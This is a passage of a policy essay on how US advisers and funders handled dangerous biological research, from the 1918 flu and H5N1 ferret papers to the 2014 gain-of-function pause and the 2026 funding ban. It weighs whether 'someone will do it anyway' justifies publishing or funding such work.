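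The report also recounts a decision in which ease of copying was a reason for restraint. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because the American programme was "pioneering an easily duplicated technology" and was likely to inspire imitators. The weapons were far cheaper than nuclear ones, so many more countries could have used them to threaten the United States. The easier a technology is to copy, the more its first developer helps others to build it. But American restraint did not stop the most determined rival, the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and secretly built the largest programme in history, with more than 60,000 people working on it by the early 1990s.

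Fink's committee compared publishing in biology with publishing in cryptography. American officials had tried in the 1980s to make cryptographers submit their papers for vetting, but settled for an informal arrangement in which many voluntarily send papers to the National Security Agency. This was manageable in a field whose leading journal printed about 20 papers a year, whereas the American Society for Microbiology alone published about 6,000 across its 11 journals. The committee concluded that mandatory controls on information in biology would be difficult and expensive, "with little likely gain in genuine security".

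The 2004 report's own figures weaken the point about volume. The microbiology society had already begun to screen papers, mainly those about pathogens and toxins on an official list of dangerous ones. Of the 13,929 manuscripts it received in 2002, it gave 313 special screening and sent two to its full publication board. Checking papers against a short list takes little work, whereas searching all of biology for anything vaguely sensitive would be hopeless. But a list misses dangerous work on anything that isn't on it.

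A second committee was more sceptical about restriction. Its report for the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), concluded that restricting information was generally unlikely to reduce the risk of misuse and would weaken defenders, who need open exchange to notice threats and develop countermeasures. It called controls adopted only in the United States "futile and likely counterproductive". The committee argued that the relevant research was spread over too many fields, and that its dangerous uses might become apparent only long afterwards. Trying to suppress a paper could also draw attention to it, as happened when the government asked a journal not to publish one on botulinum toxin in milk. This committee also made an exception for detailed recipes for making and delivering a weapon, but admitted that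 it had tried to define the exception "without much success".

Most of the 2006 committee's arguments are against a general system of secrecy, with guards, background checks and thousands of affected laboratories. They are good arguments, but they are little help in deciding whether to leave the methods out of one particular paper. The NSABB, which the government had set up on the advice of Fink's committee, soon faced that sort of question.

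### The 1918 influenza virus

The board received its first two papers to review in 2005, the year its members were sworn in. In them, scientists reported working out the complete genetic sequence of the influenza virus that killed an estimated 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and rebuilding the virus in a high-security laboratory. The board unanimously endorsed publication so that other scientists could check the findings, build on them and develop tests, treatments and preventive measures.

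The argument from replication came from two senior officials who supported the decision, Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and Julie Gerberding, then director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), they wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with "the will and means" could already use them. They added that enforcing a worldwide ban on research into such viruses would be impossible and counterproductive.

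The board had to decide whether two journals should print two papers in full. Nobody had asked it for a worldwide ban. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the scientists had "provided procedures for others to construct" what might be the most effective biological weapon then known, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005). His objection is compatible with what Fauci and Gerberding said, because the techniques could be old while the instructions for applying them to this virus were new.

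Fauci and Gerberding also called the benefits of such research "certain" and its risks "theoretical", although neither had materialized by 2005. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later became the board's acting chair, came to wish the board had taken more time. He had some regrets about the decision because of the effect it would have had on policy.

### Two papers on bird flu

The board's hardest case concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu first found in people in 1997. By 2012 about 60% of the people known to have caught it had died, but nearly all had caught it from birds. Nobody knew whether the virus could ever spread easily from person to person.

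In 2006 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, convened a panel that named this question a priority. The NIH then funded several projects, including Ron Fouchier's at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. By 2011 both teams had made altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to model transmission in people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

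Two teams used different methods and reached a similar result at about the same time. They found some of the same mutations, which Fouchier called a shock, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports. This is weaker evidence that replication is quick than it first appears, because the teams had not decided independently to do the work. The NIH had asked for it and funded both of them. One decision at the NIH could therefore have held up both teams, whereas in the model of ten groups that Bostrom and colleagues use, persuading one group to hold back barely changes the outcome.

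Eight members of the board received copies of the papers on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The remaining members soon joined in, and the board deliberated for five and a half weeks, with more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 article reprinted from *Nature*. On 21 November the board recommended a restriction for the first time, advising the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would receive the full versions.

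*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) points out that the advisers had no legal power over the journals. The government passed on their advice as a request, and both journals held the papers back while the argument continued.

Members of the board explained their unanimous recommendation to redact the details in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the possible harm to be unusually large and feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to make similar viruses. They also thought that publication would still bring most of its benefit without those details. Governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, since such a virus might arise naturally,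 and they could learn this from the result alone.

The board also worried that if the details were public, well-meaning scientists in more laboratories would work on the viruses, and a virus might escape by accident (Butler and Ledford, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, 2012). A later review, *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), says this concern was secondary at first.

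### Easy with the paper, or easy without it

Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction and thought it a slippery slope. He changed his mind because he became convinced the experiments were too easy to repeat. Six years earlier, Fauci and Gerberding had cited the availability of the techniques as a reason to publish.

The two positions are consistent if "easy" means different things in each. Casadevall was talking about how easily someone could repeat the work with the instructions. Fauci and Gerberding were talking about what people could already do without them. Publication helps an attacker to the extent that the instructions make the work easier.

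Suppose a hostile group with a decent laboratory would have a 60% chance of making the virus within a year if it had the full paper (the numbers here are invented). If its chance without the paper is 10%, withholding the details lowers the risk by 50 percentage points. If its chance is 55%, withholding them lowers the risk by only five points, and the resulting loss to public health may well be larger. So "anyone could do it" is an argument against withholding the details only if people could do it without the paper, and a reason to withhold them if people would need the paper first.

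The second probability also depends on who is trying. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers. They included the researchers, people who had overseen the work, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions, and some observed that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing because the methods were not novel. Their observation is good evidence about influenza experts, but weaker evidence about a small group with less training, whom a redaction might delay for much longer.

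### A year without experiments

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered experiments to make highly dangerous bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals, and any work with the H5N1 viruses that could already spread between ferrets. Federal agencies that carried out or paid for such research said they would observe it too. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, about 40 researchers began the pause. They extended it until January 2013.

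The pause went further than redaction because it stopped the experiments themselves. The 40 researchers involved knew one another, and many relied on a few public funders who supported the pause. A field like that can coordinate in ways a worldwide industry can't. The pause is poor evidence about what a laboratory outside the group would have done, but it shows that scientists competing over the same question can jointly suspend their work for a year.

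The signatories had good reason to expect the pause to end. Both teams had already done the experiments at issue, so they gave up only some months of follow-up work.

### Why redaction failed

Participants at the Geneva meeting agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They said that public health laboratories needed the information urgently, and that nobody could quickly build a system to send it to the right people in many countries while keeping it confidential. They preferred full publication, once the WHO had explained the research to the public and experts had reviewed its safety. They also wanted the pause in experiments to continue for the time being.

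US export controls made selective sharing harder still. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) explains that the controls exempt basic research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Research can lose this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication, and sending it to a foreign colleague may then require a licence. Publishing the methods openly could therefore be legally simpler than sharing them with only a hundred vetted laboratories.

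Restricting publication also created a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 agreement that had taken years to negotiate, countries shared samples of influenza viruses and received some of the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a plan to withhold results from them. If they had stopped sending samples in response, everyone would have had less warning of a pandemic, and restriction would have hurt defenders in the places where the virus was most likely to change.

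The developer of a closed AI model can let a hospital or an electricity company use the model without handing over the weights. The board had no equivalent option, because a scientist who received the flu methods could have passed them on. The failure of redaction in 2012 is therefore weak evidence against giving defenders access to AI models first, although vetting recipients in many countries would be a problem in both cases.

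### The reversal

The board met again in Bethesda, Maryland, on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts, questioned both scientists and received a classified briefing. They then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. His virus was a hybrid built mostly from a milder strain, it had not killed any ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some clarifications.

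NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the reasons on each side.

| Issue | The majority | The six dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | Probably not. The mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The altered viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the original strain. |
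| Would it help to detect a pandemic early? | Possibly. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too slow to catch a transmissible strain before it spread. |
| Would withholding it damage cooperation? | Yes. Other countries might think that the United States was keeping useful health information to itself. | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive in full any time soon. |
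| Should there be a way to share such details selectively? | Yes, urgently. | Yes, urgently. |

The two sides disagreed mostly about facts. Fouchier had made clear in his presentations that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it, which some members had not understood in November. The majority found this reassuring. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data to convince him that the altered virus was less virulent than its parent. Keim said that even the twelve who voted in favour were uneasy about the uncertainty.

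#### The board's test

The board favoured open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk", or the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The first condition doesn't rule out publishing a paper that would help an attacker only after years of further work, because other scientists can use those years to prepare. The second would allow the board to withhold information even if misuse were a long way off. This second condition doesn't appear in the brief statement that NSABB (2012) issued after the vote, which mentions only a significant and immediate risk.

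Neither part covers whether someone else would make the same discovery. The board did note in its findings that both teams used well-known techniques and that laboratories around the world were likely to consider similar experiments. But it listed this as a reason to write guidelines on whether such experiments should go ahead at all, not as a reason to publish.

When the board voted to publish Fouchier's paper, it also wanted the paper to leave out additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher who voted against publication, wrote in a leaked letter that Fouchier had told the meeting about another result that wasn't in the manuscript. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), the board seemed to be referring to the same result,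 though Osterholm would not confirm it. A board that thought replication made secrecy pointless would have had little reason to withhold that information.

#### Two options left out of three

In its official findings, the board wrote that the need for a secure way to share sensitive details had "never been more apparent", but it did not say that members voted for full publication because no such system existed. Some members were more open about this in interviews. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) quotes Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, as saying that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job.

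Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, had told the meeting much the same. Scientific American reports that by the time of the vote, members could in practice recommend only full publication or none. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. A member who ranked redaction first, full publication second and suppression third would have voted for redaction in November and full publication in March without changing their mind. So the reversal doesn't show that the board had come to regard the details as harmless or impossible to contain.

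Ebright's explanation of the reversal came closest to "someone will do it anyway". He thought the NIH should never have funded the work, but he called the reversal a practical decision because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. He concluded that controls have to come before the experiment, and welcomed a new federal policy requiring agencies to review risky proposals.

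### The Dutch licence

American approval was not enough to publish Fouchier's paper, because he had done the work in Rotterdam and was sending it to a journal in Washington. In March 2012 the Dutch government said it was looking into whether its export controls allowed it to block publication (CIDRAP News, *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, 2012). In April, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the US health secretary accepted the board's advice, but acknowledged that the Dutch were conducting their own review (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012).

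Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest and received it in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June. His institution went to court over whether he had needed a licence. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

The more cautious of the two governments could hold up the paper by itself, which was the unilateralist's curse in reverse. But that veto depended on Fouchier's willingness to obey Dutch law. It also covered only work done in the Netherlands, so it did not apply to Kawaoka's paper, which reported a similar discovery made in the United States.

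### After publication

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, a little over five months after the board had recommended redaction. In that time the scientists clarified their results, officials reviewed laboratory safety, and the US government issued its new policy, which required agencies to check research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. Those involved spent most of the delay deciding what to do, and it was too short to produce a new vaccine or a better surveillance network.

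The policy showed that looking for risky work in advance was feasible. The NIH examined 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and classed ten as research of concern, seven of them on influenza. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided not to consider redacting a paper or limiting access to selected readers again. Disagreement over the experiments continued after the pause ended, and the government halted funding for some of them in 2014. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

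No known attack or outbreak has come from either paper. This fits the majority's view that the information was hard to misuse quickly, but it would also be the most likely outcome if the papers had created a small yearly risk of disaster. If the added risk were 1% a year, there would be an 87% chance of no disaster in 14 years. The Congressional Research Service notes that making such a virus would require further knowledge and skill even with the published methods.

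The benefits are just as hard to measure. It would help to know whether health officials had used these particular mutations to recognise a dangerous strain sooner or choose a better vaccine. Even if they had, a redacted paper with a working system for sharing the details might have brought the same benefit.

### Reasons on paper

The board's documents are unusually detailed, but they record only the reasons the board was willing to give. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board never said how much weight each factor carried. Some of the board's evidence was secret, including the security briefing and then-unpublished field data, so outsiders can't check whether it justified the change.

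The people involved also had interests in the outcome. The NIH had paid for both studies, ran the board, and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted it had crossed his mind that he might offend his funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that his institute would retaliate "preposterous". Osterholm complained that officials had chosen one-sided speakers to get the result they wanted, which the NIH official in charge of the board denied. Most people at the Geneva meeting were flu researchers, who had their own reasons to favour openness.

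None of this proves that the decision was wrong. Every member voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, including those who opposed publishing Fouchier's, and the concern about losing access to virus samples was reasonable whoever raised it. But a committee's arguments and biases don't determine whether its decision turns out well.

Timing limited the board more than anything else. Keim said the experiments fell into at least two of the seven classes that Fink's committee had wanted scientists to review in advance. The government had never set up that review, so nobody had checked the experiments for possible misuse. By the time the manuscripts arrived, both viruses existed, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta, and the board could only advise on what to print. Five years earlier, the NIH could have considered whether to fund the experiments.

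## How governments decided what to fund

If a funder turns down an experiment, there is no result for anyone to leak. Another party that wants the same knowledge needs money, skilled staff and a secure laboratory to produce it. Limiting funding can therefore delay replication for longer than limiting publication.

A funding restriction binds only people who need the funder's money. A company, a foundation or another government can pay instead. The funder also has to guess what an experiment will produce, so it will refuse some work that would have been harmless.

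The argument that "someone will do it anyway" takes two forms in funding decisions. The first is that nature or another laboratory will eventually produce the same virus. The second is that the work will move abroad or to private funders if the government won't pay for it. American officials and their advisers have faced both arguments since 2014, and their answers have changed considerably.

### The pause of October 2014

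Several US federal laboratories had safety failures in the summer of 2014. None of them involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made officials more worried about what might happen if a virus from such an experiment escaped. On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

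Research on natural strains could continue unless it was likely to strengthen them. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. In a Q&A that November, the U.S. Government (2014) added that the pause did not cover computer modelling or experiments on isolated genes, since neither produces a live virus, and was not meant to interrupt flu surveillance.

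The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and wrote to the scientists in charge. The government stopped covered work that it funded through contracts, but asked scientists with existing grants or no federal funding to stop voluntarily. So even this well-known moratorium was compulsory only for contracts and new funding.

Officials planned to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year. It lasted for three years and two months.

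### The benefits and the risk of an accident

The government argued for the research on the grounds that influenza evolves constantly, so nature might produce these viruses anyway. If scientists know which changes would let a bird virus spread between people, health officials can watch for those changes and manufacturers can prepare vaccines or drugs. On this argument, the fact that the viruses might arise naturally is a reason to do the experiment early enough to use the results.

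The six NSABB members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper had already doubted that it would help any time soon. The officials who announced the pause called the benefits "presumptive" and wanted to compare the experiments with safer ways of getting the same information.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, published the best-known estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio* in 2014. They used American records of high-containment laboratories, where four staff infections had occurred in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or a chance of about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Published estimates put the chance that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would set off widespread transmission at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that one laboratory would start a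 pandemic in a year. Multiplying that by the number of people a pandemic could kill gives an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that a laboratory did this research.

Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that these figures did not apply to his laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff worked with extra containment, had been vaccinated against H5N1, and could receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an accident. Given these precautions, he calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory far less than once in 33 billion years.

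Fouchier was right that records covering many kinds of laboratory and pathogen may well overstate the danger in an unusually careful one. But 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe, and nobody can be that confident in a laboratory's procedures. A figure like this comes from multiplying many small probabilities as if the precautions would fail independently. One mislabelled sample could defeat several of them at once, because staff would not know that they needed the vaccine, the drugs or the quarantine. The true risk probably lies between the two estimates, which are enormously far apart.

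Accidents also change the replication argument. If two laboratories publish the same method, the second publication may give an attacker very little that the first did not, but a second laboratory that grows the virus is a second place from which it can escape. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.05% chance of causing a pandemic in a year. The total risk is about 0.5%, and it falls by a tenth if one laboratory stops, even if the other nine continue. "Someone else will do it anyway" is therefore a weak reply to a funder worried about accidents, unless refusing the money causes someone else to start the work.

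### What the Gryphon study measured

To inform the decision, the NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy. The contract was worth $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, presented it to the NSABB in January 2016. His *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016) describes an eight-month study with three parts: a numerical assessment of accidents, a partly numerical assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits.

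The study compared the risk of laboratory work on a modified virus with the risk of the same work on a natural one. This comparison helps a funder decide whether a particular modification is worth making, but it takes research on the natural strains as given. It also couldn't resolve the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier, who disagreed mainly about how often any virus would escape and spread.

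The board's working group found the results hard to interpret. In a draft of its advice, NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the group complained that there was little comprehensive data on accidents, near misses and security breaches, and that no organisation had the authority to collect all of it. At the board's meeting in May 2016, Casagrande complained that the draft did not fit well with his team's findings on experiments that help a virus evade immunity.

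### Could nature make it?

The 2016 draft proposed extra review for a small subset of gain-of-function research. A project would qualify if scientists could reasonably expect it to produce a pathogen that was highly transmissible, highly virulent, and likely to spread uncontrollably among people. The government would fund such a project only if it met eight conditions. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could work equally well, and the laboratory had to be able to respond quickly to an accident.

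Another of the eight conditions was that the pathogen must be able to arise naturally. The working group had turned a common argument for the research into a requirement. Studying a virus that might arise naturally could help people prepare for it, but making one that almost certainly never would creates a danger for no public health benefit. The group gave the example of inserting a gene that makes one microbe deadly into an unrelated airborne virus.

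This test is sensible but incomplete, because it ignores when nature could produce the virus. A virus passes whether that is next winter or in 10,000 years. In the second case, the laboratory would be creating a danger that people alive today might never have faced otherwise. According to the draft itself, making a pathogen in a laboratory might introduce a new risk of a pandemic. Borretti's "n-inevitable" would have been useful here too, although nobody knows how to estimate n for a mutation that hasn't happened.

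The working group considered banning some types of study outright, but decided that general principles would adapt better to new discoveries than a list of forbidden experiments.

#### Other countries and other money

The working group knew that American restraint would not end the research. It wrote that laboratories in several countries were already doing such experiments, and that laboratories anywhere could do them. But it didn't treat this as a reason to fund more of the experiments at home. It thought American decisions could influence the rules elsewhere, and recommended talks with other governments.

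Privately funded research was a more immediate problem. National Academies' *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a summary of that March's symposium, records the point that existing law did not really cover research without federal funding, such as industry-sponsored work. The working group recommended that the government consider ways to oversee all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it. The summary of the May meeting, NSABB (2016), shows that this was meant to include American companies' laboratories abroad. Members thought it inconsistent to consider an experiment dangerous enough to need special review but exempt it if it was privately funded. A member of the public suggested adding foreign companies that operate in the United States.

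The advisers' answer to displacement was to extend the rules to wherever the work might go. That is reasonable, but a funding agency can't do it alone. It needs a law to cover private laboratories and cooperation from other governments to cover foreign ones.

### What the pause delayed

The Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, adopted a new review framework in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The framework largely followed the board's advice, but the department replaced the working group's question of whether a pathogen could arise naturally with the question of whether it was a credible source of a future human pandemic. The new criterion is a little closer to a test of likelihood, though it still specifies no time period.

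Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told *The New York Times* that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that over the following three years the NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Nearly half of the affected projects therefore restarted before the policy changed. Flu experiments in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories were among those that waited longest. *Science* reported in early 2019 that federal reviewers had approved them the previous year, after a delay of about four years.

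Four years is long enough to matter to a small field, unlike the single year of voluntary restraint in 2012. The two laboratories were also among the few with the experience to do the experiments well. But the number of stopped projects doesn't show whether laboratories with other funders did equivalent work in the meantime, or whether anyone became safer. The American government used the time to design a review process, but did not run a programme to have vaccines or surveillance ready when the experiments resumed.

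The pause also stopped work that it was never meant to cover. The October announcement left many researchers unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, though Lipsitch called it "really excellent news". Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the board in May 2016 that many scientists had stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them. He wanted the government to name people who could tell them whether it did. A count of 21 projects leaves out this harm, which falls on the people most anxious to follow the rules.

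### Secret reviews and unseen laboratories

Reviews under the 2017 framework took place largely out of public view. In early 2023 the NSABB proposed a broader system that would cover experiments on any pathogen, even a fairly harmless one, if the result might cause a pandemic. It also wanted to end the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for more disclosure about such research, reports in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the board's preliminary advice found wide gaps in oversight. Privately funded research that might cause a pandemic was still mostly out of sight seven years after the board had recommended addressing it.

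The government responded in 2024 with a single policy for two categories of research: dual-use research of concern, and work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. The policy mainly covered research that federal agencies paid for, but it had a section on other work at institutions that received federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, it was due to take effect in May 2025. President Trump ordered officials to replace it that month.

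### The 2025 order and research abroad

Earlier advisers had worried that American rules would not reach foreign laboratories. In the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (5 May 2025), the president complained instead that the American government had been funding risky research in those laboratories. He accused the Biden administration of approving life-science funding in China and other countries where the United States had little oversight and could not reasonably expect anyone to enforce safety rules. He argued that continuing to do so might spread research on dangerous pathogens to more places without proper safeguards.

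The order told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. They also had to stop funding other life-science research in these countries that could reasonably threaten public health or security. At home, they had to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was ready.

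An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), cited laboratory accidents as a reason and asserted that they had probably caused both COVID-19 and the 1977 flu pandemic. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, and many scientists think the evidence points to infected animals. Laboratory infections with other pathogens are well documented, so the case for caution doesn't depend on how COVID-19 began.

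Cutting off American funding to foreign laboratories could reduce or increase the total risk. Some laboratories may have to stop, but any that find another funder can continue without having to meet American conditions. Suppose American grants support ten foreign projects with equal accident risks, and losing those conditions doubles the risk of any project that continues. The cut then reduces the total risk if fewer than five projects continue and increases it if more than five do. The order contains no estimate of how many would continue.

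The order does try to prevent American institutions from moving the work abroad themselves. Anyone who receives a federal life-science grant must certify that they do not run, take part in or fund dangerous gain-of-function research abroad that breaks the order's rules. An institution that violates the terms can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for new federal life-science grants for up to five years. These penalties strongly deter a large university, because sending one experiment overseas could put hundreds of unrelated grants at risk, but they don't deter a company that has never applied for a grant.

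### From suspension to ban

Two days after the order, the NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and that it intended to suspend ongoing funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it is an odd target for a rule about sudden catastrophes because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The suspensions also included some antibody research.

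The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, after missing a deadline of early September 2025. The policy replaced the 2024 rules and the earlier policies they had absorbed. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that could have serious consequences for society if it is likely to produce any of seven results, which include making a pathogen more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that might produce one of these results, but isn't likely to, needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which must make sure the research stays outside the ban.

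Funding no longer depends on whether nature could produce the same pathogen. Under the 2016 principles, an experiment to create a virus that seemed likely to emerge from poultry the next year would have been among the better candidates for funding. It could now fall under the ban, as could reconstructing the 1918 flu virus, work that the NSABB had unanimously wanted published. Officials wrote that such research should not take place at home or abroad "in any circumstance", so their reasoning doesn't depend on whether others would do it either. Their power to stop the research depends on who funds it.

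| Who pays for the research, and where | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|
| US government, in the United States | No dangerous gain-of-function research. Borderline projects go to the review body. |
| Private funder, at an institution that also receives federal life-science money | The institution must look for such research and report it every year. Officials strongly encourage it to prevent and stop the dangerous kind. |
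| Private funder, at an institution with no federal money | Nothing compulsory. Officials encourage equivalent oversight, and ignoring this may count against later applications. |
| US government, in a country of concern | No life-science research of any kind. |
| US government, in other countries | No dangerous gain-of-function research. The laboratory must meet American safety and oversight standards for other work. |
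| Foreign funder, abroad | Nothing compulsory. The United States encourages everyone to stop. |

Officials knew about the gap for privately funded research, and may have left it deliberately. The president had given them until early November 2025 to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose any legislation it needed. In a footnote to the July 2026 policy, officials conceded that stopping all such research by American organisations would require further legislation, and they left a working group to consider the options. The advisers had identified the same gap a decade earlier.

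Computer-based research also remains mostly outside the ban, as it did in 2014. Scientists may use federal money to develop software or design new forms of a biological agent on a computer, as long as no country or institution of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Officials also set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology overlap, because better design tools could reduce the laboratory work that remains. For now the government is relying on the difficulty of that work, much as it did when it let scientists publish the flu papers.

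#### Too strict or too lax

Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2014 pause, told reporters that the new policy could prove too strict or too lax, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, saw some progress towards holding other countries to American standards but wanted to spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

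Segal's alternative would reduce accidents without giving up the results, and the government has taken a step in that direction. In August 2026 the NIH (2026) published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its laboratory guidelines, now limited mainly to genetic engineering, to all biological hazards. Safer laboratories would not stop a hostile reader from copying a published experiment, so a funder worried about misuse still has to decide whether it wants the result to exist.

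The ban depends on whether research "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and officials added that those consequences should be weighed against the benefits for vaccines and treatments. Two careful scientists could easily disagree about whether a given experiment qualifies. The penalties give both a reason to avoid it, and many scientists avoided experiments that might qualify in 2014, when the definition was narrower and the penalties milder.

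Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain the rules to research institutions, and the institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. Some of the 40 projects have already been suspended for about a year and a half under what began as a temporary halt.

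## Biological work that was withheld, published or never begun

The American funding ban is too new for anyone to measure what it has delayed, but enough time has passed to assess several older cases. For each, it helps to ask what was restricted, how long others took to get the same result, what defenders did in the meantime, and what harm followed. The cases are too different to average. Some support the forecast that other people will soon replicate a dangerous result, but in some, people with money and a strong motive failed to replicate it.

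### The mousepox paper

In early 2001 Australian scientists published a paper on mousepox, a relative of smallpox. They had altered the virus in the hope of controlling mouse plagues. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. The virus also killed 60% of a naturally resistant breed, according to *Dual-use decision making*. Critics feared that someone might make a similar change to smallpox and defeat the vaccine that governments keep in reserve.

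Nobody withheld anything. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it could be. This is an unusual version of the replication argument, in which others are expected to repeat the work by accident and therefore need a warning. But an attacker could learn what to try from the same warning, so the argument works only if scientists are more likely to find the effect by accident than attackers are to look for it.

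Another group at the same Australian institution thought that the result had been predictable and that their colleagues should never have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, an expert attacker would have learned little from the paper, but a less expert one may still have learned a good deal. Lewis and colleagues suggest that scientists can share an easily rediscovered result widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably have it already. If the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, even an easy insight can be risky to publish, because many of them would never have reached it alone. These unsophisticated attackers are much the same people as the opportunists in Commey's model.

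Replication took less than three years. In late 2003 Mark Buller's team at Saint Louis University announced an even deadlier mousepox virus, which it had made to test treatments. So the first people to reproduce the result publicly were working on defenses. Some experts credit the original paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, but the anthrax letters of 2001 probably did more to secure its funding than the mousepox paper did. No known attack has been based on the finding.

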